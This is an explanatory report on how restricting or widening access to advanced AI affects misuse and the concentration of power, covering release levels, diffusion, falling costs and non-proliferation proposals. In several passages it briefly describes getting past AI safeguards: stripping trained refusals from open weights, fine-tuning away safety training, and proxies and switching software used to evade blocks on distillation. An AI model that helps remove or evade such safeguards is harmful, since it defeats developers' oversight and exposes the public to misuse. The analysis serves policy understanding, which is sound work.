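# Restricting or Widening Access to Advanced AI: Effects on Misuse and on Who Holds Power

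## What access to an AI model means and how it can be limited or widened

Access to advanced AI is the practical ability to use, study or modify a highly capable AI model. At first, the company that trains a model decides whether to make it available to its own staff, a few chosen partners, paying customers or anyone with an internet connection. That decision matters less over time because other developers catch up, costs fall and copies circulate. Researchers use the term "diffusion" for this spread of a capability from its first holders to many others. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether to slow it down or speed it up.

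People disagree about how widely available advanced AI should be because wide access makes it available to those who would use it to defraud others, break into computers or build weapons, while narrow access leaves it, and the power that comes with it, to a small number of companies and states.

### Weights, training and inference

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. Each strength is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how training sets these weights. When the network processes an example and makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold what the model has learned. They are stored as a computer file, and anyone who has that file and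 suitable hardware can run the model.

Producing the file is the expensive part. The main phase of training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less computing power (or "compute") for any one task. In 2022, Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* estimated that the compute used to develop OpenAI's GPT-3, including trial and error, cost $49 million. Running a model of similar size for a day, long enough to generate 150 million words, cost about $240. Newer "reasoning" models work through long intermediate steps before they answer, so they use more compute each time, but still far less than training does. Few organisations can make a model at the frontier (the most capable level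 that exists at a given time), but many more can run one once they have its weights.

Not everyone can use a released model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's release from access to it, which also depends on money, technical skill and how useful the model is for the task. At early-2025 prices, the chips needed to run Meta's largest downloadable model, Llama 3.1 405B, cost at least $200,000, though a user could rent them instead. A much smaller model derived from the Chinese developer DeepSeek's R1 ran on a personal computer. An easy chat interface can widen access as much as cheap hardware does, including for malicious users with little computing skill.

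### The levels of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) proposed six levels of access to AI models, though public debate often treats models as either open or closed. Later writers have adapted the scale. Five levels are enough to show where control passes from the developer to others.

| Level | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do | What the developer gives up |
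|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Its own staff | Monitor, refuse, patch, ban and withdraw | Outside testing and outside customers |
| Vetted partners | Users it has checked | The same, and choose who enters | Sole use of the capability |
| Public interface with safeguards | Almost anyone who signs up | The same, through filters, usage limits and account bans | Close knowledge of who the users are and what they do with the answers |
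| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Shape the model before release; publish updates that users may ignore | Monitoring, enforceable refusals, bans and withdrawal |
| Full release of weights, code and data | The same, plus anyone able to retrain it | The same as for open weights | The recipe as well as the product |

Developers can stop at vetted access or use it as a step towards wider release. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public over cyber security concerns and offered it only through a restricted programme (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). The Chinese developer Z.AI widened access to its GLM-5.3 model in stages. According to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Z.AI first let selected security partners test the model, then opened it to a wider group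 of users and provided a programming interface, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI co-wrote that framework, so this is partly the company's account of itself. In both cases the developer decided who got access, a decision that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would give to regulators.

With a public interface, every request passes through a point that the developer controls. The developer can block a request, suspend an account, or fix a flaw for all users at once. This control is imperfect. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, meaning train it further on their own examples, which can override its safety training.

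Developers lose the most control when they publish a model's weights. Filters are separate software, so users who run the model themselves can leave them out. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but users can remove them with further training. The developer can no longer monitor how these copies are used or ban users' accounts. Licence terms still apply but have little force. For example, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models despite an explicit prohibition.

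A developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close it again. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues count as a real barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can find a copy that somebody else saved. The developer therefore has to put its precautions in place before release.

Most models that companies describe as "open source" are only open-weight. A full release also includes the training code and data, which outsiders need to reproduce the model from scratch. Releasing these gives up little further control over the model, because the developer already gave up most of it by releasing the weights. The code and data help anyone who wants to check how the developer built the model or to build the next one.

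### How a capability reaches new actors

Publishing a model's weights is the most direct way to widen access, and the one developers control most. A government can forbid it within its own borders. Publication widens access quickly. Rethink Priorities estimated that hundreds to thousands of researchers could obtain Meta's OPT-175B, a replica of GPT-3, after its release in May 2022, when only a handful of organisations had built anything comparable.

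Capabilities also spread when nobody releases a model, partly because training costs fall. The final training run for OPT-175B cost about $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for GPT-3 two years earlier, partly because chips had improved. Cheaper computing also lets the richest developers buy more performance, so it does not by itself close the gap between developers. No single developer can stop this spread, but governments have some influence over it through the supply of advanced chips. Rethink Priorities judged that, of the inputs to AI development, compute is the easiest to govern.

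Published research is a second indirect route, because papers, datasets and software tools make the next replication easier even if the original weights stay private. Developers can hold such material back. OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by an estimated four months, and DeepMind delayed its Gopher paper by nine. But independent rediscovery limits what secrecy can achieve. The same study estimates that if OpenAI had published nothing, another group would have arrived at a comparable model, or the reasoning behind it, in about six months, with a plausible range of one to eighteen. These are one researcher's estimates from nine models of an earlier generation. The study also found that publicity about what GPT-3 could do sped up imitation more than any other optional factor, since announcing a result shows rivals that it is possible even if the developer conceals its methods.

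A model's capabilities can spread through its public interface by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In a joint cybersecurity advisory of September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese firms, including Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies described shared premium subscriptions, proxy services that hide where requests come from, and software that switches to another pathway when a developer blocks one. They concluded that the firms saved much time and money. Developers can look for these patterns and close accounts, and governments can help them share what they find, but a company that sells a model's answers cannot fully prevent customers from training other models on them.

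Anyone who stole a frontier model's weights would bypass all of these controls and would not face the legal and reputational constraints that its developer does. Bengio and colleagues report no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable state attackers. Developers can take some security measures quickly, but securing buildings and hardware supply chains would probably take years. Companies also lack the classified intelligence about threats that governments hold.

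### Misuse by many, domination by few

Suppose a company trains a model that finds serious flaws in widely used software. If it admits only twenty vetted partners, a criminal gang outside that group can't use the model. But the company and its partners can see everybody else's weaknesses, and the company decides which partners keep that access. If the company publishes the weights instead, that privilege largely disappears, and the gang gets the model too. Open release reduces the concentration of power while increasing the risk of misuse because it can't admit some people and exclude others. Solaiman described the whole scale of access as a tension between concentrating power and reducing risk.

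Large actors can also misuse AI, and keeping models from small actors does nothing to prevent that. Cottier (2022), in *Background for Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, thought that a catastrophic misuse would most likely come from a single large actor such as a government, but allowed that diffusion might one day put it within reach of thousands of actors. Open release also spreads power unevenly. The largest open-weight models need costly hardware and skilled staff, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced groups to account for most of the misuse risk at the frontier. But they add that one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and repost it for people who could not have removed them themselves.

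Three positions have formed on access to advanced AI. The first is to restrict access to keep the most dangerous capabilities from spreading to more actors. The second is to widen access so that as many people as possible can use, inspect and adapt powerful models. The third is to restrict each new dangerous capability only for the time society needs to prepare its defences, a period known as the adaptation window.

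### The quantities that determine the risk

Much of the dispute comes down to a few numbers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyber attack with the same four factors: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. For questions of access it helps to split the first factor in two and to add a term for defences. Expected harm per year is then

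H = N × m × a × p × D × (1 − r)

where N is the number of people or groups with access to the model, m the share of them who intend harm, a the attempts each makes in a year, p the chance that an attempt succeeds, D the damage from a success, and r the fraction of that damage which defences prevent. To find what the model adds, one calculates H for the same people with the model and without it, and subtracts.

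As a hypothetical example, suppose a million people have access to a model and one in 100,000 of them intends harm, giving ten attackers who each try once a year. The model raises an attempt's chance of success from 1% to 3%. If each success does $100 million of damage and there are no further defences, expected harm rises from $10 million a year to $30 million. Defences that prevent half the damage would cut that $20 million increase to $10 million. Ten times as many users, with the same share of attackers, would make the increase ten times larger.

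Restricting access mainly affects N, while safeguards affect p, often by making an attack take longer. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) models how a novice's chance of making a dangerous pathogen depends on the hours they spend, and estimates how much extra effort the safeguards require. Better software security or disease surveillance raises r, regardless of who has the model. Because the terms multiply, a very low value for one can make the others matter little. An average can also mislead when D might be enormous, as with a pandemic, because a tiny chance of success may then account for most of the expected harm.

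Reliable values are scarce. In Murray and colleagues' models, the AI systems of 2025 increased risk in seven of the nine scenarios, but the team advises against basing decisions on the exact figures. Their experts also differed far more over the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than over the chance of success, partly because a probability must lie between zero and one. Even so, the number of attackers, which access policy changes most directly, is among the terms that experts find hardest to estimate.

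The risk attributed to a model depends partly on what it is compared with. Uplift is the improvement over doing the same task without AI. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. A new open-weight model may provide large uplift but pose almost no marginal risk if an equally capable one is already free to download. Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions accumulate, so ten releases that each look harmless compared with the one before can together greatly increase the danger.

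The formula does not include domination by a few actors. For that, Cottier suggests measuring who leads in AI development, by how much, and how many others are close enough to overtake the leader.

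## Why a given AI capability becomes cheaper over time, and who gains from that

Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 by 2021. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) conclude that improvements that lower the price of a fixed result give small developers results they could not afford before, while the largest spenders use the same improvements to get even better results.

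### The access effect and the performance effect

A developer starts with a sum of money, i. Hardware price-performance, f_h, sets how many calculations the money buys, so the compute budget is b = f_h(i). Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, sets how good a model those calculations produce, so performance is p = f_a(b), provided the developer has enough training data. Putting one inside the other gives

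p = f_a(f_h(i))

Pilz and colleagues use "compute efficiency" to mean this combined relation between money and performance. It improves when chips get better and when researchers find better ways to train models. "Performance" here is a narrow measure, such as how well a model predicts text. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as write working code, and it may appear quite suddenly as performance rises.

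When compute efficiency improves, a given level of performance costs less, which is the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which is the performance effect.

If efficiency grows by a constant factor g each year, the cost of a fixed level of performance after t years is

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

where C₀ is the cost at the start. As an illustration, take a capability that costs $100 million to train and let efficiency triple every year. After four years efficiency has grown 81-fold (3⁴), and the capability costs about $1.2 million, which many companies and some universities could pay. A leader who still spends $100 million gets 81 times the effective compute, meaning a result that would have cost $8.1 billion at the start.

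Pilz and colleagues compare large investors, who spend heavily to advance the frontier, with smaller companies, which spend moderately, and individuals and academics, who spend little. The large investors reach a new capability first. By the time smaller companies can afford it, the large investors have moved on to something better. Eventually individuals can afford it too. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the interval before many others can reproduce a capability the "critical period", and they expect it usually to be short.

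This simple version assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that efficiency improvements reach everyone equally, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. None of these assumptions is quite true, as the paper acknowledges. Leaders have raised their spending much faster than others, and they keep some of their methods secret, which lengthens their lead. People who could never have trained a model can get its capabilities through public interfaces, published weights or theft, which shortens or removes the critical period.

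### Early warning from the largest spenders

The same reasoning applies to dangerous capabilities. If finding software flaws or designing a pathogen takes a very capable general model, the largest investors will probably encounter the danger first. But some specialised models need far less compute. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure model, took about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, which came out in the same year. Pilz and colleagues warn that specialised biological tools like this could help in developing weapons, and a government that watched only the biggest training runs would miss such tools. Developers can also overlook some of their own models' capabilities, which users may discover after release.

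The leaders' head start can warn governments of dangerous capabilities before they spread. Pilz and colleagues want governments to require large developers to test for these capabilities, and to set up channels through which developers report what they find. Governments can then use the critical period to prepare by screening orders for synthetic DNA, controlling laboratory equipment, or paying leading developers to build defensive tools, such as software that finds vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them.

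But a better model does not guarantee a defence. Even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. Where attack is easier than defence in this way, the paper advises governments to prepare ways to slow the spread before the capability arrives, including tighter control of access to compute. Waiting makes this harder because the access effect keeps increasing the number of developers who would have to comply.

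### How fast the cost is falling

The tripling in the example was a round number. *Chip performance per dollar*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a better figure for hardware. It estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year between 2023 and 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

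Some companies pay less than others for the same amount of computing. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered about two and a half times as much peak performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Google pays roughly what its own chips cost to make, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin.

Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure. A widely used estimate from 2024 is that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance falls by a factor of three each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews this and later studies and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. That guess includes gains from post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models with earlier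 ones that needed more compute for the same performance. Its median was also about tenfold, but the cases ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper describes the method as unreliable.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate. It measures how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls, which is close to what the access effect describes. The estimate depends on the author's subjective weights for different capability levels.

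Other studies look at the price of using a model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. After allowing for competition between sellers and cheaper hardware, it attributed about a threefold fall a year to algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the algorithmic part at 3.22-fold, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that agree on about three- or fourfold. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one measured training compute, another measured prices, and the third is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

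The table applies the formula to the same $100 million capability, using Epoch AI's hardware figure and a range of algorithmic rates.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Combined with hardware progress | Cost after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.0× | $1.3 million |
| 3× | 4.5× | $250,000 |
| 10× | 14.9× | $2,000 |
| 50× | 74.5× | $3 |

The highest rates come from short periods and a few pairs of models, and they cannot continue for years, so it is unrealistic to expect to train a frontier-class model for three dollars. The formula also covers only the final training run. AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, so a newcomer needs more money than the table suggests unless others have already published the method.

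Some of the measured progress also depends on a larger model that someone else paid to train. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the ability of the model it copied for 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the original. Distillation therefore has a large access effect and little performance effect, because it helps a developer reach a known level of capability more cheaply without showing anyone how to exceed it.

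Other improvements help large developers most. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) retrained older and newer designs at several sizes to find the source of the gains. Most came from the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and its advantage over the older design grew with scale. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, the newer design was 6 times as efficient as the older one at one compute level and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much compute. At the smallest compute budgets, a decade of algorithmic progress might amount to only a 20-fold gain, less than the gain from better hardware over the same period.

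If that is right, part of what looks like steady progress from new ideas comes from a few old ideas that help more as compute budgets grow. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that a developer whose compute had stayed fixed would have seen much less improvement. The effect favours the developers that spend the most on compute, but its size is uncertain because the study's largest experiments were about 100,000 times smaller than the frontier runs to which it extends its results.

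### Whether cheap models catch up with the best ones

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leaders' advantage will shrink anyway. Their "meek" models are those that developers train on a small, fixed budget. The argument rests on scaling laws, the regular relation between the compute that goes into a model and its error in predicting text (its "loss"):

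L = A × C^(−α) + L₀

Here C is effective compute and L₀ is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The remaining error is avoidable and shrinks as C grows. With the paper's value for α, 0.155, each doubling of C removes about a tenth of this avoidable error.

Suppose a small developer's avoidable error is 1.0, and a rival with ten times the compute has an error of 0.7, a lead of 0.3. Years later, better chips and algorithms have cut the small developer's error to 0.1 on the same budget. The same tenfold advantage in compute now gives a lead of only 0.03. However much the rival increases its spending, its lead can never exceed the small developer's avoidable error, which is heading towards zero.

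Gundlach and colleagues assume that the leading developer's spending grows about 3.6-fold a year while a small developer's stays at $1,000. The gap between their models' error widens at first, peaks a little over three years after $1,000 was last enough to train a leading model, and then narrows. With an older scaling law, the peak comes after about ten years. They call the period of large advantage a "governance window", in which regulators deal with only a few companies and those companies can learn to handle powerful models safely, but they add that a small group could use the same period to accumulate power.

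Their evidence from actual models is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, models costing between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens moved closer to the best models at any price. For models of a fixed size, a rough stand-in for a fixed training budget, the gap looked constant or growing. Cheap models often come from companies with very large training budgets, so the price comparison is better evidence that users are catching up than that small developers are.

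Whether the gap closes also depends on the measure used. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up from the same MIT group, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove that the gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. On a measure without a limit, under mild conditions, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, a rate so slow that squaring the compute adds only a constant amount to performance. They call measures on which the gap closes "meek" and the others "mighty".

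One set of data can produce both results. The evaluation organisation METR rates models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Fogelson and colleagues start a leader and a fixed-budget developer together at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and let the fixed-budget developer follow the leader's path at 55% of its speed. Their published constants give these values:

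| Years after GPT-4 | Leader's success on one-hour tasks | Fixed-budget success on one-hour tasks | Task length the leader completes half the time | Task length the fixed-budget model completes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 29% | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes |
| 5 | 96% | 69% | 37 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 97% | 14,000 hours | 67 hours |

After ten years, the leader's model and the cheaper one are nearly equal for one-hour tasks, but the leader's model can complete projects that would take a person about seven years, while the cheaper one is limited to projects of less than two weeks. These are simplified estimates that extend past trends, and the paper does not present them as forecasts.

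Much everyday work resembles the one-hour tasks. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, said in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models are good enough for many routine jobs and can cost up to 50 times less. Some misuse may also require only a good-enough model. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure, further improvement may add little to the harm. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that controls on computing power can only delay the spread of such capabilities, as long as chips and algorithms keep improving for the restricted party.

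Competition is different because the result depends on who is better. A cheap phone can beat any human chess champion, but it will lose to a stronger chess program. In financial trading or a lawsuit, a small advantage can decide who takes the whole prize. The same may be true when a hacker's model faces a defender's, where speed and the ability to adapt to an opponent have no obvious upper limit. A company can therefore keep winning contests even while its lead on ordinary tests nearly disappears.

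New kinds of ability can also reopen a gap that had been closing. The scaling argument depends on models continuing to learn from the same kind of text, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds when models learn by trial and error or from data that other models generate. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases in which the gap reopened. OpenAI's o1 moved the competition to step-by-step reasoning in 2024, and Anthropic's coding agents later moved it to long tasks on a computer. Each time, a closed developer jumped ahead, and open-weight developers caught up in about half the time the previous round had taken.

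Gundlach and colleagues' model already includes rising spending, so rising spending alone does not refute the case for convergence. But it makes a great difference on measures without a ceiling. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5-fold a year. A leader whose spending grows at that rate for four years ends with 150 times the effective compute of a developer whose budget stayed flat, even if both have the same chips and methods.

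Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference by other means. It could invent better methods or copy published and leaked ideas, but the leaders copy ideas too, and they have more compute for experiments and can pay more for researchers. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, looks most useful. It might cut the compute needed severalfold, though probably not tenfold, and the leaders could limit it by keeping their best models to themselves. They can also use more copies of those models for AI research, which may widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stays the same.

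Convergence therefore depends on progress in chips and algorithms continuing to reach everyone, and on the tasks that matter having a point at which a model is good enough. Leaders can keep a lasting advantage only if extra performance stays valuable and earns them enough to keep raising their budgets. Both can happen at once in different fields, since a dangerous capability that requires only a fixed level of performance can spread widely while the largest companies stay ahead in all competitive uses.

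Better data could show which description fits a given field. Researchers would need to follow developers whose training budgets really are small and record how their models perform on fixed tasks, on increasingly long tasks and in direct competition with the leading models. Larger experiments could show whether new training methods still favour big budgets. Fogelson and colleagues single out revenue from AI systems, because leaders cannot keep multiplying their spending if revenue stops growing with it.

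### Whether efficiency lowers total spending

In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong model with about a tenth of the usual compute. Epoch AI argued that this would increase demand for AI chips, though some commentators expected demand to fall. A better training method makes a very large training run more worthwhile, because the same money buys a better model. Businesses also use more AI services when they become cheaper, especially where AI can replace something else they pay for, such as labour.

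Economists sometimes call this the Jevons paradox, after the observation that using a fuel more efficiently can increase the total amount burned. The effect is not universal, since more fuel-efficient cars have mostly just saved their owners money. Computing has followed both patterns. Its price fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006, and spending on computers rose until 2000, when it reached about 1% of US economic output. That share then declined, perhaps because most people who wanted a computer had one.

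AI spending has so far followed the earlier pattern. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's computing bill for July to September 2026 at close to $10 billion, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. This growth could stop if AI only became a better chatbot and nearly everyone already had one. But Epoch AI reasons that if AI can do most human work, businesses might eventually spend as much on compute as they now spend on wages. That would be roughly a hundred times computing hardware's present share of the economy. In that case, falling costs would let new developers enter, while the amount needed to stay at the frontier would keep rising.

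### Why having the weights is not enough

Downloading a model's weights costs almost nothing, but the hardware to run one as large as Llama 3.1 405B can cost $200,000 or more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* notes that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply.

Agents, which work through long tasks on their own, add to the difficulty. As an agent works, the chip has to hold a growing record of everything the model has read and written. When the chip's fast memory fills up, the operator needs software that moves parts of that record to slower memory and back without stalling the agent. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry analysis firm, tests how well different systems do this. Electricity is another limit, and Artificial Analysis now rates hardware by how many agents it can support per megawatt. But these constraints are easing. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold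 in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

The model also needs a harness, the software that lets it open files, run commands and keep track of its work. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on their tests, but Opus was better to use, which they attribute largely to Anthropic's harness. In their daily work they also prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 to Kimi K3, an open-weight model with a higher test score.

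A user without chips or specialist staff can rent access to an open-weight model from a hosting company. One such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. Hosting makes open-weight models far easier to use, but it again puts a company between the user and the model, and that company can monitor requests and close accounts. Somebody who wants to avoid being watched has to obtain the hardware and run the model privately.

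How much this matters depends on the misuse. Getting a single set of instructions requires only brief use of the model, perhaps on one rented machine, while attacking thousands of computer networks at once requires many copies running for a long time. In the formula for expected harm, publishing the weights raises N, the number of people with access, but the supply of chips and skill still limits a, the number of attempts each person can make. Large companies and governments face that limit least, since they can run thousands of copies of the published model, for attack or defence.

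## The case for restricting access

People who want to restrict access to advanced AI start from the harm a single user could do. A society can absorb thousands of frauds and computer break-ins a year, but one engineered pandemic could kill millions. If AI makes destruction on that scale easy, the good behaviour of nearly all users offers little protection.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions and grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has been lucky not to draw a black ball so far, and it could not un-invent one if it did.

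Nuclear weapons might have been what Bostrom calls a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Making one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, and only nine states have them. Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently and anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. In his scenario, the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, tries to contain the discovery. Szilard can't persuade colleagues to stop publishing unless he explains the danger, which spreads the idea further. If the government closes physics departments, the banned researchers start guessing why. Scientists abroad find the same method independently. Even if glass is banned, pieces of it remain all over the landscape. Before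 long any science student can destroy a city, and a few people would do it, out of hatred or delusion, for ransom, or just to see what happens.

Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them, and whom punishment therefore does not deter. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, or more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

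Bostrom's more general hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

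The more damage an attack does, the harder it can be to carry out and still threaten civilisation. If a five-person team needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could use that year to make a pathogen that killed billions, one success would be enough to bring down civilisation, and Bostrom thinks this would probably happen within a few years. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

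Restricting access would not protect against every black ball. Bostrom also describes weapons that give powerful states a strong reason to strike first, and keeping such a weapon from terrorists would not stop a government that already has it and wants to use it. Another of his examples is technology that millions of ordinary people use for their own benefit, each doing a little damage.

### Keeping capable models from rogue actors

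Controlling access fails in Bostrom's story because the ingredients are easy to get. But frontier AI still depends on scarce chips and on model weights that a developer can guard. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a non-proliferation policy on this difference. They want to keep dangerous AI capabilities from "rogue actors" (terrorist groups and small pariah states), much as governments keep uranium from them.

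Some advocates of restricting access would still spread a technology widely if it helps defenders more than attackers. They consider restriction debatable when a technology favours attackers but the damage stays local. They would limit access when attackers have the advantage and the damage could be catastrophic, and they put biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure in this group. A pathogen can multiply while scientists are still looking for a treatment. Power and water companies often run old software that they cannot take offline to repair, so known flaws can stay open for years.

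Their policy has three layers, the first of which is compute security. Companies selling advanced chips would need a licence specifying the chips and the buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips were still at their recorded locations. A chip could also use signal delays to estimate which country it was in, and shut down if smuggled.

Information security protects the weights and the research behind them. Developers would limit which employees can access the weights, watch for insider threats and vet new staff more thoroughly. Hendrycks and colleagues aim to stop terrorists and disloyal employees, but consider it implausible to keep out a superpower's best spies. Trying would take years and drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on. They think public release may be far more dangerous than theft by a rival state, because it also gives the model to terrorists. They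 therefore propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

The remaining layer, AI security, covers models that the public can use through a developer's interface. It combines trained refusals and filters with identity checks, so a virologist with a legitimate need could get help that an anonymous user could not. Governments would test these safeguards, and the law would presume developers partly responsible if misuse of their models caused great harm.

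Releasing a model's weights removes two of the three layers and leaves only chip controls, which do little against an attacker who needs the model only briefly.

Chip controls also weaken with time. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. This supports controlling chips in any given year, but the access effect keeps reducing the number of chips needed for a given capability. They accept that non-proliferation is not a permanent solution and is meant to give governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

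The policy also requires rival states to cooperate, and Hendrycks and colleagues think self-interest can lead them to do so. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to help secure Soviet nuclear and chemical materials, because neither side would gain if terrorists got them. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan applies this reasoning to the United States and China, which make most of the leading models. He warns that without common rules, a malicious group could pick the least restrictive system in either country. Qi Haotian, a Chinese scholar responding to Chan, agrees about the danger but prefers controls on specific misuses, because broad limits on diffusion could hold back poorer countries. A ban on releasing models with expert virology skills may therefore be easier to agree on than a ban on releasing frontier models in general.

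### How the odds change with the number of actors

Suppose n actors are each able to cause a catastrophe, and each has a probability p of causing one in a given year. This p combines intent, attempts and success, which the earlier formula for expected harm kept separate. The chance that one actor causes no catastrophe is 1 − p. If the actors are independent, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

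P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table uses p = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

| Actors | Chance of a catastrophe within a year | Chance within ten years | Time until a catastrophe is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 69 years |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 7 years |
| 10,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | 8 months |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | Almost 100% | 25 days |

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), Sotos used the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation with advanced biotechnology would last. The time in the last column is roughly 0.7/(n × p). To see how large n might become, he counted people who had published scientific articles on genetic techniques. He found about 1.5 million over eight years, almost 180,000 of whom had written at least five. If 10,000 people could end civilisation and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so in a year,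 the total risk would reach 1% in about ten years. These figures are only illustrations, since Sotos notes that far fewer people actually engineer organisms, and he had no data from which to estimate p.

The formula gives every actor the same p, but this simplification matters little. If 999 of the 1,000 actors are harmless and one has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the yearly risk is 10%, compared with 9.5% when that probability is spread evenly among them. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) extends the formula to such cases by grouping actors with the same probability and multiplying together each group's chance of causing no catastrophe. The risk depends mainly on the sum of everyone's probabilities. Admitting a hundred people who want revenge might add far more to that sum than admitting 99,000 careful hospital researchers. This is a reason to vet users and not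 to judge the danger from their number alone.

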